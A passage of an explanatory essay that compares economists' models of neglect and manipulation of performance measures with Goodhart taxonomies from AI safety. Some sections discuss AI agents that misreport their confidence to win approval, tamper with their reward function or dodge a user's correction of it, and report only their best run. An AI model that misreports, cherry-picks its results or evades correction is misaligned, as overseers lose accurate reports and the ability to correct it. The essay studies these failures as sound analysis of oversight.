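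The correction differs if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change x, as it might with company accounts. People with a high x then add more to it, so the statistician has to reduce the slope instead of the intercept. With comparable numbers (a cost of 2a²/x), the slope would have to fall from 2 to about 1.46.

Both corrections require the statistician to know what manipulation costs. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in a related model by Frankel and Kartik, where people differ from one another, no correction removes the bias entirely. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which the statistician holds back part of the historical data and tests the model on it. Hennessy and Goodhart warn in their abstract that this fails to detect the bias. The data held back come from the same people, who had no reason to manipulate.

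The best response to manipulation can be to encourage it. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model a lender that predicts repayment from a figure that borrowers can inflate. In one version, each borrower decides whether to inflate the figure by a fixed amount, at a cost that varies between borrowers. When only some borrowers inflate it, the lender can't tell which figures are inflated. If the figure is a strong enough predictor, the lender can do best by giving it more weight than the historical data support, so that every borrower inflates it and the lender can subtract the same amount from each figure. If the figure is a weak predictor, the lender does better to give it less weight and discourage inflation. Both results concern only the accuracy of the predictions and leave out what borrowers spend on inflating the figure.

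*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, May 2026), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, an agent reports how likely its plan is to succeed, and the principal both pays for accuracy and uses the report to approve or reject the plan. The paper shows that if the principal can separate good plans from bad ones perfectly, the approval rule that does so gives some agents a reason to misreport.

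For example, suppose the principal wants to approve plans with at least a 0.6 chance of success. Misreporting lowers the agent's payoff by the square of the gap between its report and its real belief, and approval raises the payoff by 0.04. If the principal approves every report of 0.6 or more, agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 will claim 0.6 and be approved. If the principal instead requires a report of 0.8, an agent with a belief of 0.7 will exaggerate and be approved. An agent with a belief of 0.5 will report honestly and be rejected, because claiming 0.8 would lower its payoff by 0.09, more than approval would add. The principal therefore approves all the plans above 0.6 and none below it.

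The reports are now a poor guide to what the agents believe, since every agent whose belief is between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8. But the principal's decisions are the same as they would have been with honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the principal can set the right bar without knowing how many agents hold each belief. It does need to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, which may be hard to learn about an AI system.

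### Tampering with a reward function or with its inputs

Causal graphs can also show where an AI system might interfere with its own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of tampering. The system can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or it can change the information that reaches the program. In a school, a teacher who alters the answer key changes the function, and one who alters a pupil's answer sheet changes its input.

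Altering information about the world and changing the reward function match two of Manheim and Garrabrant's interventions fairly well. The information is an intermediary between the goal and the measure. Changing the function is close to setting the measure directly, because the system can then make the reward arbitrarily high whatever the state of the world.

Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming as tampering. In gaming, a system gets unintended reward without interfering with the reward process, as when a teacher drills exam tricks but leaves the answer key and answer sheets alone. Drilling tricks, changing the key and changing the sheets can all be manipulation in the economic sense, so tampering is a narrower category than manipulation.

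To check whether a system could gain by tampering with its reward function, a designer can draw a graph of the system's actions, the state of the world, the reward function and the reward. The designer wants the system to raise its reward by changing the state of the world. If another path runs from an action through the reward function to the reward, the system may have a reason to change the function. Removing that path removes the reason, however capable the system is. The graph can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't confirm one, because a path shows only that tampering might raise the reward.

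Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out with the mistake of rewarding rocks. The agent's reward function gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

| How the agent evaluates its plans | What the best plan is |
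|---|---|
| By whatever reward it will actually receive | Change the function to reward both, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring later changes to it | Leave the function alone, let the user correct it, and collect diamonds |
| By what the user wants, which it has to learn | Go to the user, then collect diamonds |

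The agent in the second row never touches the squares that alter its reward function, but it protects an incorrect one. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, because the designer assumed that the agent would not dodge the correction. The third design avoids the problem only under further assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects nothing else in the world. That assumption would fail if, for example, other agents could inspect the function and used it to decide whether to cooperate.

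This analysis works only after someone has decided which part of the world counts as the reward function. The special squares on the grid have that role only because the designer assigned it to them. Similarly, an evening spent with the answer sheets counts as manipulation only once someone has listed it as a separate action.

Wireheading is easier to place on a causal graph than among the four Goodhart variants. The system changes the reward function or its output without affecting the goal. This is manipulation no matter who does it, although Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal Goodhart if a designer did it and adversarial Goodhart if an AI system did.

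## Adversarial Goodhart: why it covers both neglect and manipulation

An adversarial failure can be either neglect or manipulation, because "adversarial" describes who acts, while "neglect" and "manipulation" describe what the action does to the goal and the measure.

Adversarial Goodhart started out close to pure manipulation. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) gave the example of aspiring basketball players who lie about their height, but its explanation was broader. The agent's and principal's goals conflict because they depend on the same resources, and an agent who knows the measure has a reason to make high scores coincide with what the agent wants. This also applies to a teacher with a fixed number of hours and a bonus for arithmetic scores.

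Manheim and Garrabrant later split the variant in two. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has its own goals from the start and acts knowing that the principal will select on the measure. In a *cobra effect*, the principal offers an incentive and the agent responds to it.

### The cobra formula is an incentive contract

The name comes from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of such a reward as

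agent's new goal = agent's old goal + principal's measure

This is the contract in the economists' linear model. Without a bonus, a teacher's payoff is the salary minus the cost of effort. With a bonus, it is

salary − cost of effort + b × measure

The two formulas are the same when b is 1, and any other incentive strength only changes the units of the measure.

The formula doesn't determine whether the best-paid action is useful. Breeding a cobra to kill it doesn't reduce the number of wild cobras, so it is manipulation. Killing the slow cobras along the road and leaving the ones in people's houses is neglect, though the same reward encourages it.

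Any agent in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory therefore counts as adversarial if their response to the incentive weakens the link between measure and goal. That includes an honest teacher who drops science to teach more arithmetic. Suppose good teachers used to get good results in both subjects, so that arithmetic scores also predicted science results. Once some teachers trade science for arithmetic, the scores predict science results less well, and agents whose goals differ from the district's have caused the change. This is true even if the teachers worked full hours and told the district about the new timetable.

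"Adversary" is a strange word for someone who teaches to the test. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* puts the responsibility on the principal, who chose the test, and argues that "teaching to the test" should be called "not testing for the outcomes you want".

Manheim and Garrabrant write that agents create these effects by "following any of the earlier paradigms", meaning the regressional, extremal and causal variants. In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent intervenes by changing an ignored cause of the measure, such as the use of past papers, or a shared cause of the measure and the goal, such as how a teacher divides the week, which affects both arithmetic scores and total learning.

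In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the formula is the same but the agent selects instead of intervening. For example, an automated research agent might run a method ten times and report the best run. This selection makes the regressional error worse, and it can also produce an extremal effect if it pushes the measure far enough.

### Who acts and what changes

The adversarial variant works through the other three, so the four variants can't be matched one to one with the economic categories. A grid with the actor in the rows and what changes in the columns works better.

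| | Nothing changes (the actor picks among existing cases) | The division of valuable work changes | Only the measure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The principal acts** | A district picks its ten top-scoring schools: neither category | A district moves science hours to arithmetic in every school: neglect | A teacher, as principal, raises weak pupils' marks to encourage them: manipulation |
| **The agent acts** | | A teacher drops science to earn a bonus: neglect | A teacher alters answer sheets to earn a bonus: manipulation |

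In the two right-hand columns, the row determines the Goodhart variant (causal at the top, adversarial at the bottom) and the column determines the economic category. The research agent with its ten runs belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because it raises the reported score without improving the method.

### When the agent wants to be chosen

The empty cell is for an agent who picks among existing cases without changing the work or anyone's score. Manheim and Garrabrant's main model of adversarial misalignment fits there. They name it after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will be subject to corruption. The model has two equations:

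- principal's measure = principal's goal + X
- agent's measure = agent's goal × X

The agent selects first, keeping only cases that score well on its own measure. The principal then selects from what is left.

Suppose a district committee chooses a textbook from a list drawn up by a publisher's representative. The committee wants a book that teaches well, but it is also swayed by glossy pictures, which are the X in the equations. The representative wants to sell a profitable book. The list starts with eight books, one for each combination of +1 or −1 for teaching, gloss and profit. The representative crosses off the glossy books with low profits and the plain books with high profits, which are the books where profit × gloss is −1. Half of the four remaining books are profitable, the same share as before, so the representative has gained nothing yet. But the committee then picks the book with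 the highest total for teaching and gloss, and the only remaining book with that total is profitable. On the original list, a profitable book and an unprofitable one would have tied for first place.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) calls the agent's choice of measure "purely parasitic" because it is useless to the agent until the principal selects.

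This case doesn't fit either economic category. The representative has not neglected any work or raised any book's score, and the pupils get a good textbook with or without the interference. The harm begins when the representative is choosier. Suppose teaching quality, gloss and profit are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero. If the representative keeps only the tenth of books with the highest profit × gloss, the list fills up with very glossy and very plain books, and the variance of gloss rises to about 2.3 times what it was. An extra point on the committee's measure then goes with about 0.3 points of teaching quality instead of 0.5, so the agent has made the principal's regressional error worse.

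The linear contract describes the representative poorly, because the representative's reward comes from the committee's choice, not from a payment for each point that a book scores. Economists study such rewards as signalling, in which people act to influence what someone else concludes about them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who inflate their own data, a practice more common than pruning a list.

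One of their applications is a college that awards scholarships according to a test score, x. Students differ in their preparation, η, which the college wants to reward, and in their gaming ability, γ, which covers skill at studying to the test and the support available for it. The college sets

award = β × x + a constant

so β is the extra award for each extra point. Raising the score above its natural level η costs the student (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m reflects how easy the test is to manipulate. A student adds points until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives

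x = η + mβγ

If every student had the same γ, all scores would rise by the same amount and the college could subtract the increase. Because γ varies, manipulation adds an error to the scores. This is the regressional equation, measure = goal + error, except that the error grows as the college relies more on the measure.

Take m = 1, and let η and γ be unrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the college chooses the best constant, the average squared gap between the award and the student's preparation is

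(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the college's failure to respond fully to real differences in preparation, and the second is its response to gaming.

| Weight on the score, β | Correlation of score with preparation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The score is a perfect guide as long as no award depends on it. A college that relied on scores from before the scholarship existed would set the weight β at 1 and do no better than if it gave everyone the same award. If it re-estimated the relationship each year and adjusted β to match, it would settle at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59, but the data produced at that weight would justify 0.74, so the college has to commit to using less of the information than it could. A college competing with others for students may be unable to make that commitment, and Frankel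 and Kartik treat 0.68 as the likely outcome in a competitive market.

In the linear model, the principal lowers b partly because effort is a burden on the agent. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the college ignores the burden of gaming on students and lowers β only to keep the scores informative. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming produces nothing of value, so all gaming in their model is manipulation. If the ability to study for a test, γ, also helps in later courses, the college might want to reward it as well. Their conclusion can reverse if the college cares enough about this ability.

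A companion paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), finds that when stakes are higher, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the data to one more observer can therefore make it less useful to those who already had it. For example, a school test could become less useful to teachers once colleges start to look at it.

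Signalling can also be wasteful without hiding anything. If better-prepared students can raise their scores more easily and students differ in no other way, the college can work out each student's preparation exactly, even though everyone has spent effort on looking good. Frankel and Kartik, in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, show that for one family of cost and benefit functions the wasted share of the surplus is B/(B + S), which is half when B and S are equal. B measures how strongly the reward responds to being seen as better, and S measures how quickly better candidates' cost advantage grows.

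### Manipulation that helps the principal

Some manipulation leaves the principal better off. The accounting scholar Joel Demski (1998), in *Performance Measure Manipulation*, modelled a manager who smooths income by moving reported output between good and bad periods. (He is not the Demski who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*.)

The manager works for two periods and produces zero, one or two units in each. In Demski's numerical example, each possible unit succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.2 if not. Only the manager sees the first period's output. Before reporting it, the manager may get an early look at whether one of the second period's two units has succeeded. At the end, everyone learns the total for both periods. An auditor rejects any report that the total might later expose as false, so a manager who has had no early look must report honestly.

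A manager who produced nothing in the first period but knows that one unit is on the way can report one unit now. A manager who produced two, and knows that one of the next two has failed, can report one and save the other for later. Both moves are manipulation because neither changes total output.

If nobody could misreport, the employer's cheapest contract would pay the manager 12,929 for a period with no output, 20,228 for one unit and 20,545 for two. Two periods with one unit each would pay 40,456 in total, while a period with none and a period with two would pay only 33,474. Under that contract, a manager who produced none in one period and two in the other would gain by reporting one unit in each.

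Whether smoothing helps the employer depends on who can do it. Suppose only a manager who works hard in both periods gets the early look, perhaps because hard work brings closer knowledge of the customers. The chance to smooth is then a reward for effort, and a smooth record is some evidence of effort. Smoothing also makes pay less risky, which benefits a risk-averse manager. Demski shows that the employer can then motivate hard work for less than 40,277, the expected cost when misreporting is impossible. A contract that kept such a manager honest would cost 40,407.

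If the manager can get the early look without working hard, smoothing only adds noise to the reports and never lowers the employer's cost. The employer must then either tolerate the smoothing or change the pay scheme to discourage it.

The favourable case need not involve a Goodhart failure. Suppose the hard-working manager gets the early look 40% of the time. With honest reports, a first report of zero, one or two units gives a forecast of total output of 1.60, 2.60 or 3.60. With smoothing, the forecasts are 1.51, 2.60 and 3.67. The low forecast falls because a report of zero now means that the manager had no later unit to borrow, or no early look at one. With smoothing, the first report accounts for 54% of the variation in total output, up from 50%, even though it misstates the first period's output about 6% of the time. Someone who cared only about the first period would still prefer honest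 reports.

Demski's result depends on everyone eventually learning the true total. The principal would find it harder to benefit from a manager who could also inflate the total. Still, the model shows that the grid identifies the kind of action, but not whether it harms the principal.

### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, the forum post that questioned the regressional variant, also makes two objections to the adversarial one. The first is that Garrabrant defined the regressional, extremal and perhaps causal variants statistically, but the adversarial variant in terms of agents. This mix makes it very hard to show that the categories neither overlap nor leave gaps. The critic has since more or less accepted the mix, because Goodhart's law doesn't seem to fit any single formalism.

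That concedes too much. The variants do overlap, and the grid allows for it by treating the actor and the mechanism as separate questions.

The other objection is that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, though on reflection the critic would keep it and subdivide it. One of the post's examples shows why. Bonuses for reporting higher earnings led executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, to inflate earnings statements and to pursue short-term gains at the expense of long-term profit. Inflating the statements is manipulation, while pursuing short-term gains is neglect, at least where the gains are real. The critic asks whether this example belongs in the same category as wireheading, and an economist would answer that only the inflated statements do.

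Manheim replied under the post that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This is the best defence of the category, because a label that identifies only the source of the pressure can cover many mechanisms without harm. But it also means a principal learns very little about how to fix a failure from knowing that it is adversarial.

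Manheim had already tried to subdivide the variant himself. In the forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he wrote that his earlier list with Garrabrant was incomplete and focused "far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". His 2018 paper has five categories instead:

- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not expect. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
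- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much time competing for grants that less research gets done.
- *Adversarial optimization*: an agent exploits the gaps in another's model, as in the textbook example.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an agent plants false evidence or hides true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews.
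- *Goal co-option*: an agent takes control of the system that another runs on and changes its reward function or its output.

Spoofing fits the economists' idea of manipulation well, as does goal co-option when it raises a score. The pricing programs had no adversary. But the honest teacher who drops science still fits none of Manheim's five categories, because he treats incentives as something that can create or magnify any of them. His list separates kinds of interference much better than the original variant did, but it does not separate neglect from manipulation.

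### Does manipulation require intent?

The definitions of "adversarial" Goodhart and "manipulation" don't require hostility or deceit, though the words suggest them. Manheim writes that a multi-agent failure may or may not involve malicious behaviour. The economic definition of manipulation mentions only the action's effects on the goal and the measure. In slides for a talk on the scholarship model in *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik list three readings of gaming ability: skill at manipulation, private gain from a better result, and willingness to cheat. The equation for the score is the same for all three.

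The definition of manipulation could include intent, but its scope would depend on which intent it required. If intending to raise the score were enough, the teacher who drops science for a bonus would be a manipulator, and most neglect would count as manipulation. An intention to mislead is closer to the everyday meaning. Requiring it would still cover the teacher who alters answer sheets, but would change how other cases are classified.

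A school that makes pupils pad their essays because it sincerely believes long essays are better would no longer count as manipulating the marks, though it would inflate them just as much. Demski's manager would be hard to classify, because the manager conceals which reports are false, but the employer wrote the contract expecting some false reports. Whether an AI system that learned an exploit in training counts as manipulating the measure would depend on whether it has intentions, which we can't determine from its scores or its effect on the goal.

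We also can't tell from someone's intention to mislead whether anyone is misled. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) examine the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying. In standard economic models of communication, a listener allows for an informed speaker obscuring the truth. Srivastava and his colleagues ask why the listener couldn't make the same allowance for a bullshitter, and whether the listener would be any worse off. Similarly, someone reading a score needs to know how scores relate to the goal once everyone has responded to the incentive. We can use the scholarship model to work this out without considering anyone's motives.

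You also can't tell from an agent's intent whether it has broken a rule. Manheim describes traders who lure others into buying or selling to profit from the price change. Some use real trades, while others post orders that they plan to cancel at once, which is illegal. Both groups mean to mislead, but only the second puts false evidence into the market.

The definition is simpler without intent, which can be considered separately because it affects blame and helps predict what the agent will do next. The school that padded essays by mistake will probably stop once someone explains the problem. A teacher who altered answer sheets for a bonus still has the same reason to look for another way to raise scores after losing access to the sheets.

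## Telling neglect from manipulation in data, and choosing a remedy

When a school district's scores rise faster than its pupils' learning, the district can't see what its teachers did to raise them. It has the scores, perhaps the answer sheets, and with luck the results of another test. Researchers face the same difficulty, as the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke explain in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011). Their example is an American job-training programme that judged its centres partly by how many trainees had jobs at the end. Some studies found that managers preferred applicants who were already close to finding work. That preference is a failure only if those applicants gain less from training than others would, and few data sets show what people would have earned without the training.

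### The link between measure and goal, before and after

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, proposed a test that doesn't require observing what agents do. A researcher estimates the correlation between the measure and the goal before and after an organization starts rewarding the measure. In their multitask model, the correlation falls if agents respond in ways that serve the measure better than the goal.

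Courty and Marschke applied the test to the job-training programme. Around 1990, the US Department of Labor switched from rewarding centres for trainees' employment on the day they left to rewarding employment and earnings three months later. They compared the link between the new measures and the programme's goal before and after this change, and found evidence consistent with distortion. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe the support as weak.

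A fall in correlation does not show which kind of failure occurred. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, an earlier version of the paper, took it as a sign of gaming, whereas the published version refers to distortion. To learn more about the failure, they use the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together in their original units. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. According to Sloof and van Praag, if overall incentives have not weakened, a fall in covariance is conclusive evidence of gaming, meaning unproductive action that raises the measure and harms the goal. If only the correlation falls, agents may just be putting productive effort into the wrong tasks.

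An example shows how far this rule separates neglect from manipulation. Suppose quality across training centres has a variance of 100, and the measure equals quality plus luck, which has a variance of 25. Once centres are rewarded for their scores, they raise them by amounts that have a variance of 100 and are unrelated to quality or luck. They do so either by falsifying results or by moving staff from long courses, which the measure omits, to job placement, which adds as much to the goal as to the score.

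| What the centres do | Covariance of measure and goal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (no reward) | 100 | 0.89 |
| Falsify results | 100 | 0.67 |
| Give up courses worth half as much as the added placement work | 150 | 0.89 |
| Give up courses worth the same | 100 | 0.67 |
| Give up courses worth 1.5 times as much | 50 | 0.30 |

Falsifying results produces the same figures as giving up courses worth as much as the placement work. When the lost courses are worth half as much, the correlation doesn't fall, so the test would miss the neglect. The covariance falls only in the last row, which shows neglect without falsification. The rule for detecting gaming therefore seems to work only when tasks don't compete for staff time. When they do compete, a falling covariance is a sign of harm, whether or not anyone has cheated. If every centre raised its score by the same amount, neither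 the correlation nor the covariance would change.

The correlation can also fall when nobody responds to the incentive. Sloof and van Praag studied listed American companies that began paying executives according to Economic Value Added, roughly profit after tax minus a charge for the capital used to earn it. A company might adopt this measure because it had recently tracked shareholder returns unusually well. Some of that fit would be luck and would disappear in later years even if executives behaved exactly as before, which is regressional Goodhart in the choice of measure.

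To allow for it, they compared each company that adopted the measure with similar companies that did not. They conclude that the measure is distorted and that executives game it, but add that it may still be better than the alternatives. Their test does not show what the executives did.

### Traces of manipulation

Manipulation is easier to identify when an action makes sense only because of the scoring rules. The job-training programme originally gave centres up to 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job, so a centre could report employed trainees at once and wait for the others to find work. Courty and Marschke's chapter reports that this raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

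At the end of the year, a centre well above its target could report its remaining unemployed trainees and still earn the award. A centre with no chance of an award could also report them, so that they wouldn't count against it the next year. But a centre just above its target had a reason to delay reporting some of them. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the reporting dates. Poor teaching or a shortage of staff wouldn't explain why the date depended on how far a centre was from its target.

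Training raised trainees' earnings less at centres that made more use of tactics such as moving a date. It also raised earnings less for people in training in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were more likely to cut training short. Courty and Marschke conclude that staff were spending time managing the figures instead of training people. Manipulation had led to neglect, so a researcher who found only the smaller earnings gains could easily have missed the manipulation that caused them.

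In schools, the answer sheets provide more direct evidence. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used Iowa Test scores from grades three to seven to look for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. Marginal Revolution's *Teacher cheating* (2004) quotes Levitt's examples of teachers changing pupils' answers or filling in blanks. A teacher who does this in a hurry is likely to put the same answers on many sheets. The class's scores also jump that year and fall back the next, because the pupils haven't learned as much as the scores suggest.

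Strange answer patterns and suspicious score changes can each have an innocent explanation. Pupils who had the same lessons may make the same mistakes, and a class may have a lucky year. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classes that showed both signs. Suppose a district has 1,000 classes and lists the 50 with the strangest answer patterns and the 50 with the most suspicious score changes. If the two signs were unrelated, about two or three classes would appear on both lists. If 40 did, chance could account for very few of them.

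Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because careful cheating can leave few traces. They find that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they warn particularly about schemes with a sharp cut-off between success and failure. This fits the earlier example in which an agent faked nothing until the incentive reached a threshold.

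Their follow-up, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, tested the method on classes whose results had not yet been questioned for any other reason. In 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in classes where the method had indicated likely cheating. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains, which suggests that good teaching had produced them.

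Cheating at the estimated rate can't explain much of a large rise in average scores. If 5% of classes added 20 points by cheating, the district's average would rise by only one point. A district whose average was inflated by five points would need to look for a more common cause.

### Coaching, the hard middle case

A broader check is to compare results on the rewarded test with those on a test that carries no reward. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, divides the responses that can inflate scores into reallocation, coaching and cheating. In reallocation, teachers move time towards the material the test covers. In coaching, they concentrate on incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions. Reallocation is neglect if the dropped material matters, and cheating is manipulation. How to classify coaching depends on what pupils gain from it.

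Suppose a teacher shows pupils how to solve an equation on a multiple-choice test by trying each of the four answers. The first lesson may help them learn a little algebra, and may make the test more accurate if some pupils had been losing marks because they didn't know the format. By the tenth lesson, they are gaining marks but no longer learning any algebra. The coaching is then manipulation, and if it takes time away from algebra lessons, it also causes neglect.

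The different responses should leave different traces:

| Source of the gain | Supervised retest in the same format | Different test of the same subject | Test of a subject that carries no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Gain remains | Gain remains | No fall |
| Hours taken from another subject | Gain remains | Gain remains | Scores fall |
| Coaching | Gain remains | Most of the gain disappears | Scores fall if coaching takes its hours |
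| Altered answer sheets | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | No fall |

Jacob and Levitt's method would not identify coaching. The pupils answer the questions themselves, so a supervised retest would confirm their scores. Comparison with a different test would reveal the inflation, but reallocation within a subject can produce nearly the same pattern. If a teacher drops geometry because it rarely appears on the rewarded test, part of the gain will also disappear on a broader one. To distinguish the two, the district would have to compare results on individual questions. If pupils can't solve familiar kinds of equation without the four answer options, coaching is the likelier cause. If they solve those equations but fail at geometry, the teacher has probably neglected geometry.

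The evidence can be mixed, as it was in Chicago, which attached stakes to test scores in 1996–97. Brian Jacob's 2005 study found that maths and reading scores rose sharply. According to Courty and Marschke's chapter, he also found that teachers moved away from science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education and held more pupils back a year. Teaching less science is neglect, but moving a weak pupil out of the tested group may be manipulation, unless the pupil needed the placement.

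Jacob also found that younger pupils made no corresponding gain on a state exam without stakes. Coaching might explain that, but so might pupils trying harder on the test that counted. Comparing a rewarded test with an unrewarded one can show that a gain didn't carry over, but not that a teacher caused the difference.

### Remedies for each variant

In his original post, Garrabrant suggested remedies for each of his four variants. Most of them target the mechanism that makes the measure fail, so a principal can use them without knowing whether the failure is neglect or manipulation.

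For regressional Goodhart, he recommended choosing a measure that correlates more closely with the goal, and still picking the case with the highest score. A principal who also wants to know how good that case really is can check it with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. For example, a district could pick schools on one year's test and estimate their learning from the next year's.

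This advice suits a principal who only selects, because a good predictor can be a bad basis for pay. In Sloof and van Praag's example, client satisfaction may be good evidence that a salesperson is doing well until the company pays for it and the salesperson starts giving products away.

Garrabrant's remedy for causal Goodhart is to select cases without changing them, or to work out the causes before intervening. A district that leaves its schools alone doesn't cause neglect by moving science hours or manipulation by handing out past papers. But this doesn't protect the district if the schools want to be selected, because they may then intervene themselves.

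For extremal Goodhart, he recommended choosing options that score well without lying far outside familiar cases. One method is quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the best. Another is regularization, which penalizes solutions that are too complex or extreme. Early stopping in AI training follows the same idea. These methods can prevent neglect that turns harmful at high scores and faking that starts at a threshold, provided the principal stops soon enough. They do little to stop an agent who tampers even at low scores.

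He had less to offer against adversarial Goodhart, and wrote that avoiding it is very difficult in theory. He suggested keeping the measure secret from the people being judged, though he doubted that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. He also proposed choosing a very simple measure and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have little room to influence the result, but he stressed that this was not a good plan. To choose a remedy, a principal needs to know more than that a failure is adversarial, because it may be neglect, manipulation or both.

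### Remedies for neglect and manipulation

The economists' remedies depend on what agents do in response to the measure:

| Remedy | Against neglect | Against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives | Reduces it, but may also reduce useful work | Reduces it, and can stop it completely if faking starts at a threshold |
| An extra measure | Works if it covers the neglected task | Works only if it is harder to fake, or if honest work raises both measures more cheaply |
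| Separate jobs | Works if the tasks were competing for one person's time | Works if it takes scoring away from the person who gains |
| Audits | No direct effect | Work if they make the action harder, riskier or less profitable |
| Discounting the score | No direct effect | Corrects the reading if the principal knows how inflated it is |

Only two of these remedies help with the error that comes from selecting on luck when nobody responds to the measure. An extra measure averages out some of the noise, and discounting the scores corrects the overestimate. A district that invites the heads of its ten top-scoring schools to give talks, for example, has no bonus to reduce, and invigilating the tests would not remove luck from the scores.

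Courty and Marschke's chapter also recommends a different response to each behaviour. For neglect, which they call "marginal misallocation", they usually prescribe finer measures or a supervisor's judgment. They call manipulation that uses no resources and leaves the goal unchanged "accounting manipulation", and say an organization can allow for it by discounting the score. They call action that raises the score while wasting resources or harming the goal "gaming", and say organizations should eliminate it.

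An audit can judge actions afterward instead of examining every one in advance. American car dealerships, for instance, seem to have relied more on superiors' later judgment when a measure was easy to manipulate. But such judgment only deters manipulation that a superior can recognize, and coaching may look like ordinary teaching.

### Uncertainty about which task will earn more

Keeping agents uncertain about their rewards is an old idea. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which parts of the syllabus an exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer and colleagues worked out when the benefits of such uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

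The two tasks in their model are substitutes for the agent, who alone knows which one is easier, but the principal needs a balance of both. If the agent knows the pay rates, the principal can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. (They consider only contracts in which pay ends up as a straight-line function of the results.)

Alternatively, the principal can commit to picking one of two pay schedules at random after the agent has done the work. Suppose a district will pay either 3 per unit of arithmetic and 1 per unit of science, or the reverse, with equal probability. A teacher who puts 10 units into arithmetic will earn either 30 or 10. A teacher who puts 5 into each subject will earn 20 under either schedule. The average is 20 in both cases, so a teacher who dislikes risk has a reason to split the time. That reason gets stronger as the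 two rates become more unequal.

The scheme can work even when both schedules and their odds are public, as long as nobody can predict the draw. That makes it more robust than Garrabrant's remedy of secrecy, which fails once the agent discovers the measure. But it depends on the agent disliking risk. A teacher who cared only about average pay, and found arithmetic slightly easier, would still teach arithmetic alone.

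The principal must also pay a risk-averse agent more to accept the uncertainty. For any such random scheme, some transparent contract produces the same total effort with less risk, though not the same balance of effort between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract is better if the agent has no private information about the tasks, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both, or if balanced effort matters too little to the principal.

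They prove that the random scheme beats every transparent one in three settings. In the first, the agent finds the two tasks almost equally easy, so a little risk is enough to make the agent balance work between them. In the second, the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. In the third, the noise in the two measures is small or highly correlated. Balancing the two pay rates would then do little to spread the agent's risk, so the principal gives up little by making them unequal.

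This is a remedy for neglect, since both tasks in the model have value. It gives much less protection against manipulation. A teacher who can alter both the arithmetic and the science papers is safest altering some of each, just as an honest teacher would teach some of each. If the papers are still in the teacher's cupboard when the district announces the draw, the teacher no longer faces any uncertainty and can alter whichever paper pays more.

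### When the wrong diagnosis makes things worse

Adding a measure can do harm if the district mistakes manipulation for neglect. In the earlier example of the full test whose papers the teacher keeps overnight, the best incentive strength is 0.5. At that strength, the teacher supplies half a unit of each subject and 0.71 units of tampering, and the surplus is 0.5.

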